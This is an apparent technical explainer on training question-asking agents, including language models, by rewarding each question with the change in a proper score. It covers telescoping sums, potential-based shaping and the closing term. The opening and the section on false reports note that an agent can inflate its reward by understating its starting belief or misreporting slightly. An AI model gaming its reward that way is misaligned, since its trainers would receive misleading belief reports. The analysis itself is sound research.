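# Rewarding questions by score improvement: telescoping rewards, potential-based shaping and the inflation of measured gains

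## Question-asking agents, running beliefs and proper scores

Rewarding questions by score improvement is a way to train an agent that has to find something out by asking. After each reply, the trainer scores how well the agent's current beliefs fit the truth, using a formula statisticians developed for grading probability forecasts, and rewards the agent with the change since the previous score. Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to the last score minus the first, because the scores in between cancel. This connects them to potential-based reward shaping, which adds rewards to a learning problem without changing which behaviour is best. It also means an agent can inflate its total reward by understating what it already believed, which lowers the first score.

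An agent tries to identify a hidden answer y from a set of possible answers. It asks at most T questions, choosing each new one in light of the replies so far, and then gives a final answer. The trainer knows y throughout. At every point, the agent assigns a probability to each possible answer. Let p_0 be these probabilities before any question, p_1 the probabilities after the first reply, and so on up to p_T. The sequence (p_0, p_1, ..., p_T) is the agent's running belief, and p_0 is its starting belief.

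Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, built this setting from the game Twenty Questions. The hidden answer is a secret word, and the agent, a small language model, has 20 turns to name it by asking yes/no questions. A larger language model answers as the user. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took real requests to a commercial AI assistant and removed the user's goal and most of the details, so that a request for a five-point summary of an article becomes "Help me work on this article". The hidden answer there is a set of facts about what the user wants, and a simulated user reveals a fact only when the agent asks about it. Without training, models rarely ask for such facts. Over half of the 5,000 real queries that Zhang and colleagues analysed lacked critical information, and the models they tried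 asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases.

A much smaller game is enough to show the arithmetic. The hidden answer is one of four equally likely animals (dog, cat, hawk, owl), and the agent can ask yes/no questions. "Is it a mammal?" leaves two animals whatever the reply. If the reply is yes, "Does it bark?" leaves one. Two questions always identify the animal if each one halves the remaining set.

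### Proper scores

A score S(p, y) is a number for belief p when the truth is y, with higher numbers better. Using p(y), the probability the agent gave to the true answer, as the score is a bad choice because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose there are two possible answers and the agent believes the first with probability 0.8. If it reports q for the first answer, its expected score is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. This grows with q, so the agent does best by claiming certainty, which raises its expected score from 0.68 for an honest report of 0.8 to 0.8 for a report of 1.

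A proper score removes this temptation. The score is proper if an agent that believes p can never raise its expected score, computed with its own probabilities, by reporting some other q:

Σ p(i) S(p, i) ≥ Σ p(i) S(q, i) for every q, where i runs over the possible answers.

It is strictly proper if every q other than p does strictly worse. The standard account is Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, and the definitions here follow the 2005 report version by the same two statisticians. They trace the general idea back at least to 1952. Two strictly proper scores matter most for question-asking agents:

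- the log score, log p(y)
- the quadratic score, 2p(y) − Σ p(i)²

The quadratic score, which Brier proposed in 1950, is also called the Brier score. Published versions differ by constants. For example, Gneiting and Raftery subtract a further 1 from the quadratic score. These constants are harmless, because either score stays strictly proper if it is multiplied by any positive number and any amount that depends only on the true answer is added. Chen and Vaughan (2010) write the two formulas in this general form in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*.

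That the log score is proper takes one line and one fact about logarithms, namely that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Subtract the expected score of the honest report p from that of another report q, summing over the answers to which p gives some probability:

Σ p(i) ln q(i) − Σ p(i) ln p(i) = Σ p(i) ln(q(i)/p(i)) ≤ Σ p(i) (q(i)/p(i) − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

So no q scores better than p, and q ties with p only if q(i) = p(i) for every i. The last step relies on the reported probabilities adding up to no more than 1. Without this limit, an agent could report 1 for every answer and get a perfect log score while knowing nothing.

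The scores below are for the animal game when the true answer is the dog. Logarithms are base 2, so the log score is in bits.

| Point in the game | Belief (dog, cat, hawk, owl) | Log score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | −2 | 0.25 |
| After "Is it a mammal?" (yes) | ½, ½, 0, 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| After "Does it bark?" (yes) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both scores rise at different rates as the agent's belief approaches the true answer, but they differ more in how low they can go. The quadratic score never falls below −1, while the log score is minus infinity if the agent gave the true answer probability zero.

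### What a false report costs

The misreporting cost is the expected score that an agent loses by reporting q while believing p. For the log score it is Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For the quadratic score it is Σ (p(i) − q(i))², the squared distance between them. Gneiting and Raftery call this quantity the divergence function and write the report first and the belief second. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) call it the discrepancy function in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*.

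Go back to the two possible answers, and let the agent believe the first with probability 0.8 but report 0.2. Under the log score it loses

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits

in expectation. That is more than a perfect halving question gains. The quadratic cost of the same false report is 0.72.

A proper score penalizes large misreports heavily but small ones hardly at all, because the loss shrinks roughly with the square of the gap when the report is close to the belief. An agent that believes 0.8 and reports 0.75, for example, loses about a hundredth of a bit. A small side benefit is therefore enough to make a slight misreport worthwhile.

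The guarantee of a proper score also applies only to an agent that cares solely about its expected score on this one report. For a trained model, "incentive" is shorthand for the fact that training makes behavior more frequent if it raised the average reward, whether or not anything in the model resembles a decision to lie.

### Stated beliefs and read-off beliefs

When the agent is a language model, the numbers p_t come from a belief readout, which is a procedure for extracting them from the model. There are two main kinds. The trainer can ask the model to state its probabilities in words or digits, or compute them from the model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a phrase gives the probability of the whole phrase. Auzina and colleagues use the second kind.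 After each reply, they append a fixed prompt about the secret to the conversation so far and compute the probability the model assigns to the true word.

This yields only the probability of y, which is all the log score needs. The quadratic score also needs the probabilities of the alternatives, since Σ p(i)² runs over all the answers, and in an open-ended game there may be no list of them. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, the log score is the only proper score (up to constants like those above) that depends solely on the probability of the actual outcome. This is a good reason to prefer the log score with language models.

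*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) treats the running belief as an abstraction and does not assume that the model stores a list of probabilities. It measures belief quality by the probability given to the truth. That works as a description of the agent's progress, but as a reward for a stated belief it would be the improper score from the two-answer example. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats the printed number and the token-based one as separate measurements, and assumes neither to equal the other or the correct probability given the evidence. One of his reasons is that a model spreads probability over synonyms. If the secret is "sofa", a reply that moves probability from "sofa" to "couch" lowers the token-based number even though the model is no further from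 the answer.

Prompt wording also has a large effect on measured confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. Across five open models and four question sets, the average token-based confidence in the same answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them. A trainer who compares readouts from two points in a conversation should therefore use the same extraction prompt at both. Even then, some of the difference may come from the conversation having grown longer.

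Still, the token-based readout carries information. Auzina and colleagues had their models read games played by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the probability they assigned to the secret word rose over the turns, and it rose more in games that ended in success.

### One reward at the end

The remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. An episode is one complete run of the task, here one conversation from the first question to the final answer. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do next given what has happened so far, and it may involve chance. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

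r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + ...

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards, and *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that practitioners set γ very close to 1. An optimal policy has an expected return that no other policy exceeds. A rollout is one sampled episode, and several rollouts from the same prompt form a group.

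The outcome reward is the reward for the task itself, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus any penalty for asking questions. It measures what the trainer wants, but it is a poor training signal because it doesn't show which questions helped. Suppose the agent in the animal game asks "Is it alive?", then "Is it a mammal?", then "Does it bark?", and correctly answers "dog". It gets a 1 even though the first question was wasted. An agent that answers "dog" without asking anything will be right a quarter of the time, and will then get a 1 too. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) replays finished games to measure each question separately, because a model can guess right after weak questions or fail after informative ones.

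Averaging over enough rollouts would separate useful questions from useless ones, because useless questions don't raise the success rate and, if asking is penalized, they lower the return. But rollouts with a simulated user take a lot of compute, and successes are rare early on. The 4-billion-parameter model that Auzina and colleagues started with found the secret word in about 13% of test games, so in most games every question would have earned zero, even the good ones. Training with one reward spread over the whole game raised the success rate to about 24%. When they added a reward for the change in belief after each question and credited each question separately, it reached about 34%. Because they changed two things at once, the whole difference can't be attributed to the added reward.

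Zhang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They found that the natural reward for a dialogue, the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for length, did not distinguish good intermediate questions from bad ones, so they built a separate reward for each turn. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) suggests using information gain for this purpose, which is the amount by which a question is expected to reduce uncertainty. Information gain does not depend on which answer is true. A trainer who knows the true answer, y, can instead score the agent's belief against it before and after every question.

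## Paying each question by the improvement in score

The reward for question t is the improvement in score after its reply:

r_t = S_t − S_(t−1)

Over an episode of T questions, these rewards add up to

(S_1 − S_0) + (S_2 − S_1) + ... + (S_T − S_(T−1)) = S_T − S_0.

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to S_T − S_0. This is true of any sequence of numbers, so it holds in every episode and not only on average. It holds even if the questions are poor, the replies are false or the agent's beliefs are wrong, and the score doesn't have to be proper. The only condition is that the trainer adds the rewards without discounting them (γ = 1).

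With the log score, the total is log(p_T(y)/p_0(y)), so it depends only on the ratio of the true answer's final probability to its initial one. The same cancellation applies from any question t onwards, so the rewards from t to the end of the episode add up to S_T − S_(t−1).

The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Das, Kottur and colleagues trained two programs to play a guessing game about photographs. The answerer saw the photograph, while the questioner saw only a one-sentence caption. After each question and answer, the questioner predicted a long list of numbers that an image-recognition network computes from the photograph. Both programs earned a reward equal to how much closer this prediction had moved to the true list. Das and colleagues showed that the intermediate scores cancel when the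 rewards are added up, and described the sum as the overall improvement due to the dialogue. *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (2018) kept the same reward and presented it as an incentive for information gain in each round.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Asking the Difficult Questions*, used a probability instead of a distance. Their agent asks yes/no questions to locate one object in a picture, and a separate program, the Guesser, uses the dialogue to assign each object a probability. Part of the agent's reward is the rise in the Guesser's probability for the right object. This reward is a change in p(y), and p(y) is an improper score for a stated belief. That does less harm here because the Guesser produces the probabilities, so the agent can't directly overstate them.

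Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, use a version without probabilities. They train one agent to search for documents and another to write the answer. After each search, they give the writer all the documents found so far. The score is 1 if the documents are sufficient and the writer would answer from them, and 0 otherwise. Each search earns the change in score, which is 1, 0 or −1, so the rewards still telescope.

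### How the score divides the credit

In the animal game, where the answer is the dog, the log score rewards "Is it a mammal?" and "Does it bark?" with 1 bit each. The quadratic score rewards them with 0.25 and 0.5, so the second question gets two thirds of the credit. All published versions of the quadratic score divide the credit this way, because added constants cancel when the scores are subtracted and a multiplier scales every reward equally.

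The gap widens in a longer game. Suppose there are 1,048,576 equally likely words, and each of 20 questions halves the number remaining, until one is left. Under the log score, every question earns 1 bit. The quadratic score of a belief spread evenly over n words is 1/n, so the first ten questions together earn less than 0.001, and the last one earns 0.5. The quadratic reward would therefore give the early questions almost no signal, which is the problem per-question rewards are supposed to fix.

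Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give a reason for the difference by asking what news is worth to somebody with a decision to make. With two possible answers, a person might act if the probability of the first exceeds some threshold r. News has value for this person only if it moves their belief across r. Frankel and Kamenica show that, with two possible answers, every measure of information that comes from a decision problem corresponds to a weighted collection of these threshold decisions. The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives each threshold a weight of 1/(r(1 − r)), which grows without limit as r approaches 0 or 1.

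The log score gives large rewards for small increases in very small probabilities. With two possible answers, raising the true one from 1% to 2% earns 1 bit, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. The quadratic score gives about 0.04 for the first step and 0.5 for the second. For an agent that starts with thousands of candidates, the log score is probably more useful, but it makes the reward sensitive to tiny probabilities that a belief readout may not measure well.

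### Misleading replies

So far every reply has been true. Now suppose the true answer is still the dog, but the reply to "Is it a mammal?" is right 90% of the time, and the agent knows this. If the reply is "yes", Bayes' rule gives the dog and the cat 0.45 each and the hawk and the owl 0.05 each. If the reply is "no", the numbers swap.

| Reply | Chance | New probability of dog | Log reward (bits) | Quadratic reward |
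|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (correct) | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.85 | +0.24 |
| No (misleading) | 0.1 | 0.05 | −2.32 | −0.56 |
| Average | | | +0.53 | +0.16 |

The question is as good as it was before, but one time in ten it earns a large negative reward. The average reward of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between the reply and the hidden answer, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. With the log score, the average reward equals the mutual information whenever the agent's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each answer is true given the replies so far.

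First, fix the reply. Because the new belief p_t is calibrated, it gives the true chances of each answer, and the expected reward is

Σ p_t(i) log(p_t(i)/p_(t−1)(i)).

Under the log score, the improvement expected after a reply, calculated with the new belief, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the new belief to the old one. It can't be negative, because it is also the expected score lost by reporting the old belief after hearing the reply. The average of this divergence over the possible replies is the mutual information between the reply and the unknown being predicted.

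The quadratic score works the same way, with squared distance in place of the divergence. In the example, each of the four probabilities moves by 0.2, so the squared distance is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16. Frankel and Kamenica prove in general that each such measure of information has a matching measure of uncertainty, and that the expected information from a reply equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For the log score, the matching measure is entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), which falls here from 2 bits to an average of 1.47. For the quadratic score, it is Σ p(i)(1 − p(i)), which falls from 0.75 to 0.59.

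A negative reward in one episode is therefore weak evidence against a question. Das and colleagues treat a question-answer pair as low quality if its reward is negative, but when replies are noisy, this rule will sometimes reject the best question available. Averaging over many rollouts corrects the error, since a useless question averages zero and this one averages 0.53. Setting negative rewards to zero would remove the penalty, but the rewards would no longer add up to S_T − S_0.

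The reward for a question also depends on how reliable the answerer is. A question that halves the possibilities is worth 1 bit if the answerer is always right, but 0.53 bits if it is wrong a tenth of the time. An agent trained on this reward should learn which questions its answerer can handle, as Das and colleagues saw. Their questioner first learned to imitate human questions, and after reinforcement learning it moved to questions that the answering program was better at answering.

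The reward also depends on how well the agent updates. Suppose it treats the 90% reply as 99% reliable. A correct reply then earns 0.99 bits and a misleading one −5.64, for an average of 0.32. This is 0.21 bits below the mutual information, because the agent claims 99% when 90% is right. An agent that fully trusts every reply gives the dog probability zero after a misleading one and earns minus infinity. The average reward equals the mutual information only if the agent weighs the replies correctly, so a low average can mean bad questions or bad updating.

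### Repeated questions and the order of questions

If an agent asks "Is it a mammal?" twice and gets the same true reply, the second reply doesn't change its belief, so S_t = S_(t−1) and the second question earns zero. A reworded question that changes nothing also earns zero, so the trainer doesn't need a rule against repetition or a program that detects paraphrases. If each question carries a penalty, the repeat lowers the return.

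Repeating a question can be useful when replies are noisy. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the second adds 0.21 bits of information on average to the 0.53 from the first, but it adds nothing if the answerer would make the same mistake again. The reward reflects this difference as long as the agent's beliefs account for whether mistakes repeat.

The order of the questions changes how the credit is divided but not the total. If the agent in the noiseless game asks "Does it bark?" first and hears "yes", it knows the answer. It earns 2 bits for that question and would earn nothing for then asking "Is it a mammal?". In the original order, it earned 1 bit for each. The total is 2 bits either way, because the starting and final beliefs are the same.

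Frankel and Kamenica make a property like this one of three requirements for a measure of information, which in their setting assigns a number to each move from one belief to another. They require that the number be zero when the belief doesn't change, that it never be negative, and that the expected total from two pieces of news be the same in either order. They prove that the measures that meet all three requirements are exactly those that give the value of news in some decision problem. They require equal totals only in expectation because, if the totals had to be equal in every case, only a measure that is always zero would meet the other two requirements. Score improvements have equal totals in every episode in which the final belief is the same, and they can do this without always being zero because they can be negative.

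Rewarding an agent for how far its belief moves, rather than how much closer it gets to the truth, fails the order requirement. Suppose two answers are equally likely and the reward is the distance that the probability of the first one moves. A perfectly reliable reply moves it by 0.5. A 90% reliable reply followed by a perfectly reliable one moves it by 0.4 and then by 0.18 on average, for a total of 0.58. The agent ends up with the same knowledge but receives a larger reward for getting the less reliable reply first. Frankel and Kamenica show that the same is true of any reward that is a distance in the mathematical sense. The reward that Das and colleagues used is different because it compares each prediction with the truth, not with the previous prediction.

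*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) has a milder version of the problem. In one of the paper's games, a language model has to find a secret number, and most of its reward for a question is the fraction of the remaining candidates that the reply rules out. Two questions that each halve the candidates earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while one question that leaves a quarter of them earns 0.75, although the agent knows just as much afterwards. The log score would give 2 bits in both cases. But *ECHO* compares each reward with what other rollouts earned at the same turn instead of adding the rewards over the episode, so the unequal totals have less effect.

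### Facts that are useful only together

Two switches control a lamp, and the lamp is on exactly when one switch is up and the other is down (an exclusive-or). Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. The hidden answer is whether the lamp is on, and the agent can ask about the position of each switch.

Before any question, the agent gives "on" a probability of ½. After hearing that the left switch is up, it still gives ½, because the answer now depends on the right switch, so the first question earns 0. The second reply determines the answer and earns 1 bit. If the agent asks about the right switch first, that question earns 0 and the one about the left switch earns 1 bit. Whichever question comes first looks worthless, even though the second is useless without it. The quadratic score gives 0 and 0.5, so changing the score doesn't help.

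If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, an agent that maximizes each reward separately won't ask the first question, because asking it gives −0.1 and silence gives 0. An agent that maximizes the sum of the rewards will ask both questions, since together they give 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The first agent can go wrong even if there is no penalty for asking. Suppose it has two questions and can also ask a neighbour, who reports whether the lamp is on and is right 90% of the time. Asking the neighbour earns 0.53 bits, more than asking about either switch, so the agent does that first. Neither switch then adds anything by itself. The agent can gain a little more by asking the neighbour again, but it never reaches the full bit it would have got from the two switches.

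Frankel and Kamenica explicitly set this issue aside. Their measures value a piece of information in isolation, and they note that other available information may substitute for it or complement it. The total can be the same in either order even if the first question earns zero, since both orders then give 0 + 1.

A question's credit depends on which rewards the training method counts. If the method counts all the rewards from question t onwards, the credit is S_T − S_(t−1), and both switch questions get 1 bit. If it counts only r_t, the first switch question gets nothing. Das and colleagues wrote down the sum as their objective but trained on each round's reward separately, because they found that treating the whole dialogue as one episode did not distinguish its good exchanges from its bad ones. For example, the wasted question "Is it alive?", asked before the two halving questions, has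 a reward of 0 but gets 2 bits of credit when the later rewards count, the same as "Is it a mammal?" would get in its place.

Nath and colleagues also credit each question with its own turn's reward. This worked well in their number game, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the success rate of much larger commercial models and asked fewer questions that ruled nothing out. But the game suits judging each question alone, because its questions concern properties such as parity, divisibility and range, and the answer to any of these usually shrinks the set of candidates immediately. An exact exclusive-or is the opposite extreme. Searches for an answer that depends on a chain of facts probably lie in between, since the first link may raise the probability of the right answer only slightly.

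### Gains measured against an altered conversation

Two methods from 2026 measure improvement against something other than the previous belief. Both train language models to answer questions with a search engine, and measure the model's average log-probability per token of the correct answer.

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the real conversation up to a search with copies that replace the retrieved documents with random ones from searches for other questions in the same training batch. The reward starts from the log-probability of the correct answer given the real documents, minus its average given the random ones. Liang and colleagues call this an information gain but note that it is strictly a log-likelihood ratio evaluated at the correct answer.

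The advantage is that both conversations have about the same length and layout. A plain difference between consecutive turns also includes any change in the model's probabilities that comes from the text getting longer, and it mixes the effect of the search with that of the reasoning in the same turn. When Liang and colleagues used an empty context for the comparison instead of random documents, results were worst, mainly on questions that need several searches.

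When gains are measured against random documents, they no longer sum exactly to the total improvement. If B_t is the average score with random documents at step t, the gains add up to Σ(S_t − B_t), which equals S_T − S_0 only if the differences between B_t and S_(t−1) cancel. Irrelevant documents can distract the model and push B_t below S_(t−1), and then even a search that neither helps nor hurts earns a reward. The lamp problem also remains, because with only the first switch in the context, the real document is no better than a random one.

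Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, address that problem directly. They argue that evidence from an early search may become useful only in combination with later evidence. So they wait until all the searches are over, replace one search and its results with a placeholder, leave everything else in place, and measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Both switch questions now earn 1 bit. But the method has trouble with overlapping evidence:

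| Questions, in order | Score improvements | Loss from leaving each out | Total gain, S_T − S_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left switch, right switch | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| "Is it a mammal?" twice | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| "Is it a mammal?", "Does it bark?" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 |

If two searches find the same fact, removing either one doesn't lower the score, so neither gets any reward, even though the fact was valuable. In the last row, "Does it bark?" makes "Is it a mammal?" unnecessary in hindsight. The losses add up to more than the total improvement when facts depend on each other, and to less when they overlap.

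In real conversations, a later query can also contain what an earlier search found. Suppose one search finds the name of a film's director and the next looks up where that director was born. The second query includes the name, so deleting the first search doesn't remove it, and the first search's measured contribution is too small. This is a problem for a method meant to credit early steps.

Zhu and colleagues still report better results with it. Across seven question-answering datasets, their model gave exactly the right answer 32.6% of the time on average, 5.3 percentage points more than IGPO, a method that rewards the difference between consecutive turns. They also discard any reward whose sign changes when it is standardized within a group of rollouts. Tests with parts of the method removed indicate that this filter and the leave-one-out comparison each helped, so the 5.3-point gain cannot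 be credited to the comparison alone.

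## Matching the reward to the shaping theorem

A trainer who wants correct final answers will usually add the score improvements to an outcome reward. The additions should speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, but extra rewards often do change it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged.

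Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the danger with a bicycle. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the trainer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal but no penalty for steps away from it, riding one step forward and one step back earns 3 and loses 2, so the agent does best by going back and forth forever. Klassen cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles around the starting point. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes the problem, because no loop then earns a net bonus.

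### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which are problems where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the agent's action and chance. The trainer assigns a potential Φ(s) to every state and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Ng and colleagues proved that the policies that are optimal with F added are exactly those that are optimal without it.

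Telescoping gives a short proof. Let an episode pass through states s_0, s_1, ..., s_N, where s_N is the state after the end. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

Σ γ^t (γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)) = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0), where t runs from 0 to N − 1.

If Φ(s_N) = 0, this leaves −Φ(s_0). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking of policies. In a problem that never ends, γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

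Starting the same sum from a later state s shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in s by Φ(s). An action that was 0.05 better than another therefore keeps that advantage. Klassen points out that this holds for any policy the agent follows afterwards, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward can't be written as a potential difference, then there is some Markov decision process (MDP) in which it makes a worse policy look best. The same reward may still be harmless in other MDPs, and the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes the qualification "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

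*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives the exact condition under which following the added rewards is safe for one particular task. After every possible history, each action that is best for those rewards must also be best for the final outcome. A trainer can rarely check this without already knowing the best policy, so a guarantee that covers all tasks at once is attractive.

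### Using a score as the potential

For a question-asking agent, the natural potential is the current score, Φ = S(p_t, y) = S_t. The theorem then sets several conditions.

The discount factor in the shaping term has to be the one in the return. Plain improvements S_t − S_(t−1) match only a return with γ = 1. If the trainer discounts them anyway, they add up to

−S_0 + (1 − γ)(S_1 + γS_2 + ... + γ^(T−2) S_(T−1)) + γ^(T−1) S_T.

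The middle part rewards the score at every point along the way, so the agent gains by being well informed early. In the animal game with γ = 0.9 and the log score, asking "Is it a mammal?" and then "Does it bark?" earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 bits, while asking only "Does it bark?" and hearing "yes" earns 2. With the matching rewards γS_t − S_(t−1), both routes earn 2.

Under the matched reward, the agent receives (γ − 1)S_t for a question that teaches it nothing, which is 0.2 bits at the start of this game. Later rewards shrink by enough to cancel this, but a trainer who inspected rewards one at a time would think they encouraged uninformative questions. With γ = 1, the reward for such a question is zero, and the trainer doesn't have to decide whether a "step" is a question or a token.

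The state can be the entire conversation. The agent computes its beliefs from all the replies so far, so a potential based on beliefs has to depend on history. This is allowed because the full history contains everything the next reply and reward depend on. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) develop this idea in *BAMDP Shaping* for agents that start out not knowing which of several decision problems they are in. In their formulation, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the state includes everything the agent has seen and done, so gathering information moves the agent to a new state. They prove that adding γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1)) to the reward, where φ is any potential over histories, preserves the best ways of exploring and learning.

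In one of their examples, which is close to question asking, an agent's reward is the fall in the entropy of its belief about how its environment works. This is a potential difference when γ = 1. Like other rewards for information gain, it doesn't depend on which answer is true, whereas a potential of S(p_t, y) does.

Lidayan and colleagues also treat ordinary reinforcement learning, where the trainer wants a policy that acts only on the current physical state, but the potential depends on the entire training history. Their guarantee for this case requires a potential that is bounded and never falls. The log score is unbounded and can fall. This doesn't matter for question asking if each conversation starts afresh and the trainer sets the potential to zero when the conversation ends.

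The potential can also depend on the answer y, even though the agent can't see it. The theorem still applies if the state includes y. The shaping rewards in every episode then add up to −S(p_0, y). This sum depends on y, but the trainer picks y before the agent acts, so the average sum is the same for every policy.

Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best, and that matters here. If the state includes the answer y, the best policy is to name y immediately, which the agent can't do because its policies can depend only on the conversation. But these policies are a subset of all policies, so shaping preserves their ranking too, and the best way to ask questions without knowing y stays the best.

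This argument fails if the agent can influence which answer counts as true, for example if a simulated user decides what it wants only while replying. The rewards also have to stay hidden from the agent during the conversation. An agent that saw its reward after each reply could work out which candidates had become more likely and infer part of the secret from that. Finally, −S_0 is the same for every policy only if the agent can't choose its own starting belief.

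### The closing term

The last condition is that the potential is zero after the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) deals with this requirement, which is easy to miss because nothing seems to happen after the final answer. When the agent answers, it moves from a state with potential S_T to one with potential 0, so the trainer must add a closing term of 0 − S_T to the reward.

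In the animal game with the log score and γ = 1, the agent can ask both halving questions, only the first, or neither:

| Questions asked | Improvements (bits) | Closing term | Total with closing term | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the closing term, the shaping rewards add up to −S_0 = 2 bits whatever the agent does, so they don't change the task. Without it, they add up to S_T − S_0. Since S_0 is constant, omitting the term in effect adds the final score, S_T, to the objective.

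Subtracting a constant from the potential can't replace the closing term. The constant cancels out of every difference, and the final scores in the table are −2, −1 and 0, so no single constant makes all of them zero. The trainer also has to add the closing term however the conversation ends. If agents that run out of questions don't get it, they receive up to 2 bits less than if they had answered one step earlier.

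The closing term is largest for the agent that knows least. This does no harm if the training method credits each action with all later rewards as well as its own, because an agent that stops early misses the rewards for the questions it didn't ask. If the method credited each action only with its own reward, answering in ignorance would earn a large reward, and the agent would learn to do that.

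Whether to leave out the closing term depends on the goal. If the trainer wants the best possible final belief, the objective is S_T and the plain improvements are the right reward. Adding the closing term would make every policy equally good, so there would be nothing to learn. If the trainer has a separate outcome reward, leaving out the closing term changes the task.

### A question that isn't worth its price

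Suppose there are two possible answers and the agent gives the likelier one a calibrated probability of 0.8. If it answers now, it will be right 80% of the time. Asking one more question reduces the reward by 0.15 but will leave the agent 90% sure of one answer or the other, so it will be right 90% of the time. Under the outcome reward, stopping is better, because the expected reward is 0.80 for answering now and 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 for asking first.

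The expected final log score is −0.72 bits if the agent stops and −0.47 if it asks. Adding these to the outcome reward gives 0.08 for stopping and 0.28 for asking, so the choice flips. The table gives the same comparison in terms of payments, taking the belief of 0.8 as the starting belief:

| Expected reward | Stop | Ask, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Improvement in log score | 0 | 0.25 |
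| Total without closing term | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Closing term | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Total with closing term | 1.52 | 1.47 |

The closing term brings back the original preference for stopping, and the margin is again 0.05.

Giving the score a smaller weight reduces the problem but does not remove it. With a weight below about 0.2, the improvement in this example is too small to change the choice, but it would still change the choice if the penalty for asking were closer to the question's benefit. If the penalty were only 0.05, the outcome reward alone would favour asking, and the missing closing term would do no harm.

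The agent can even choose to ask a question that has no effect on its answer. Suppose that half the time the reply makes it certain of the likelier answer, and half the time it lowers that answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.6. The agent gives the same answer in both cases, so it is right 80% of the time whether or not it asks. But asking raises its log score by 0.24 bits on average. If 0.15 is deducted for asking, the outcome reward is 0.65 for asking and 0.80 for stopping, while the total without the closing term is 0.89 for asking. The final log score rewards knowing how sure to be, which is useful to a forecaster but doesn't help an agent that only has to name the right answer.

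Wu and colleagues studied choices of this kind in trained models. In their test task, a model must identify a hidden target. It can call tools that give noisy evidence, with a penalty for each call, or it can answer and end the episode. The best choice at every point can be computed exactly. Models trained on different rewards made different decisions, and bringing the step-by-step rewards closer to what was best for the outcome also brought the decisions closer to it. The differences also appeared in a pretrained language model. Wu and colleagues used potential-based shaping as the outcome-preserving version of the step rewards.

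### What shaping changes while the agent learns

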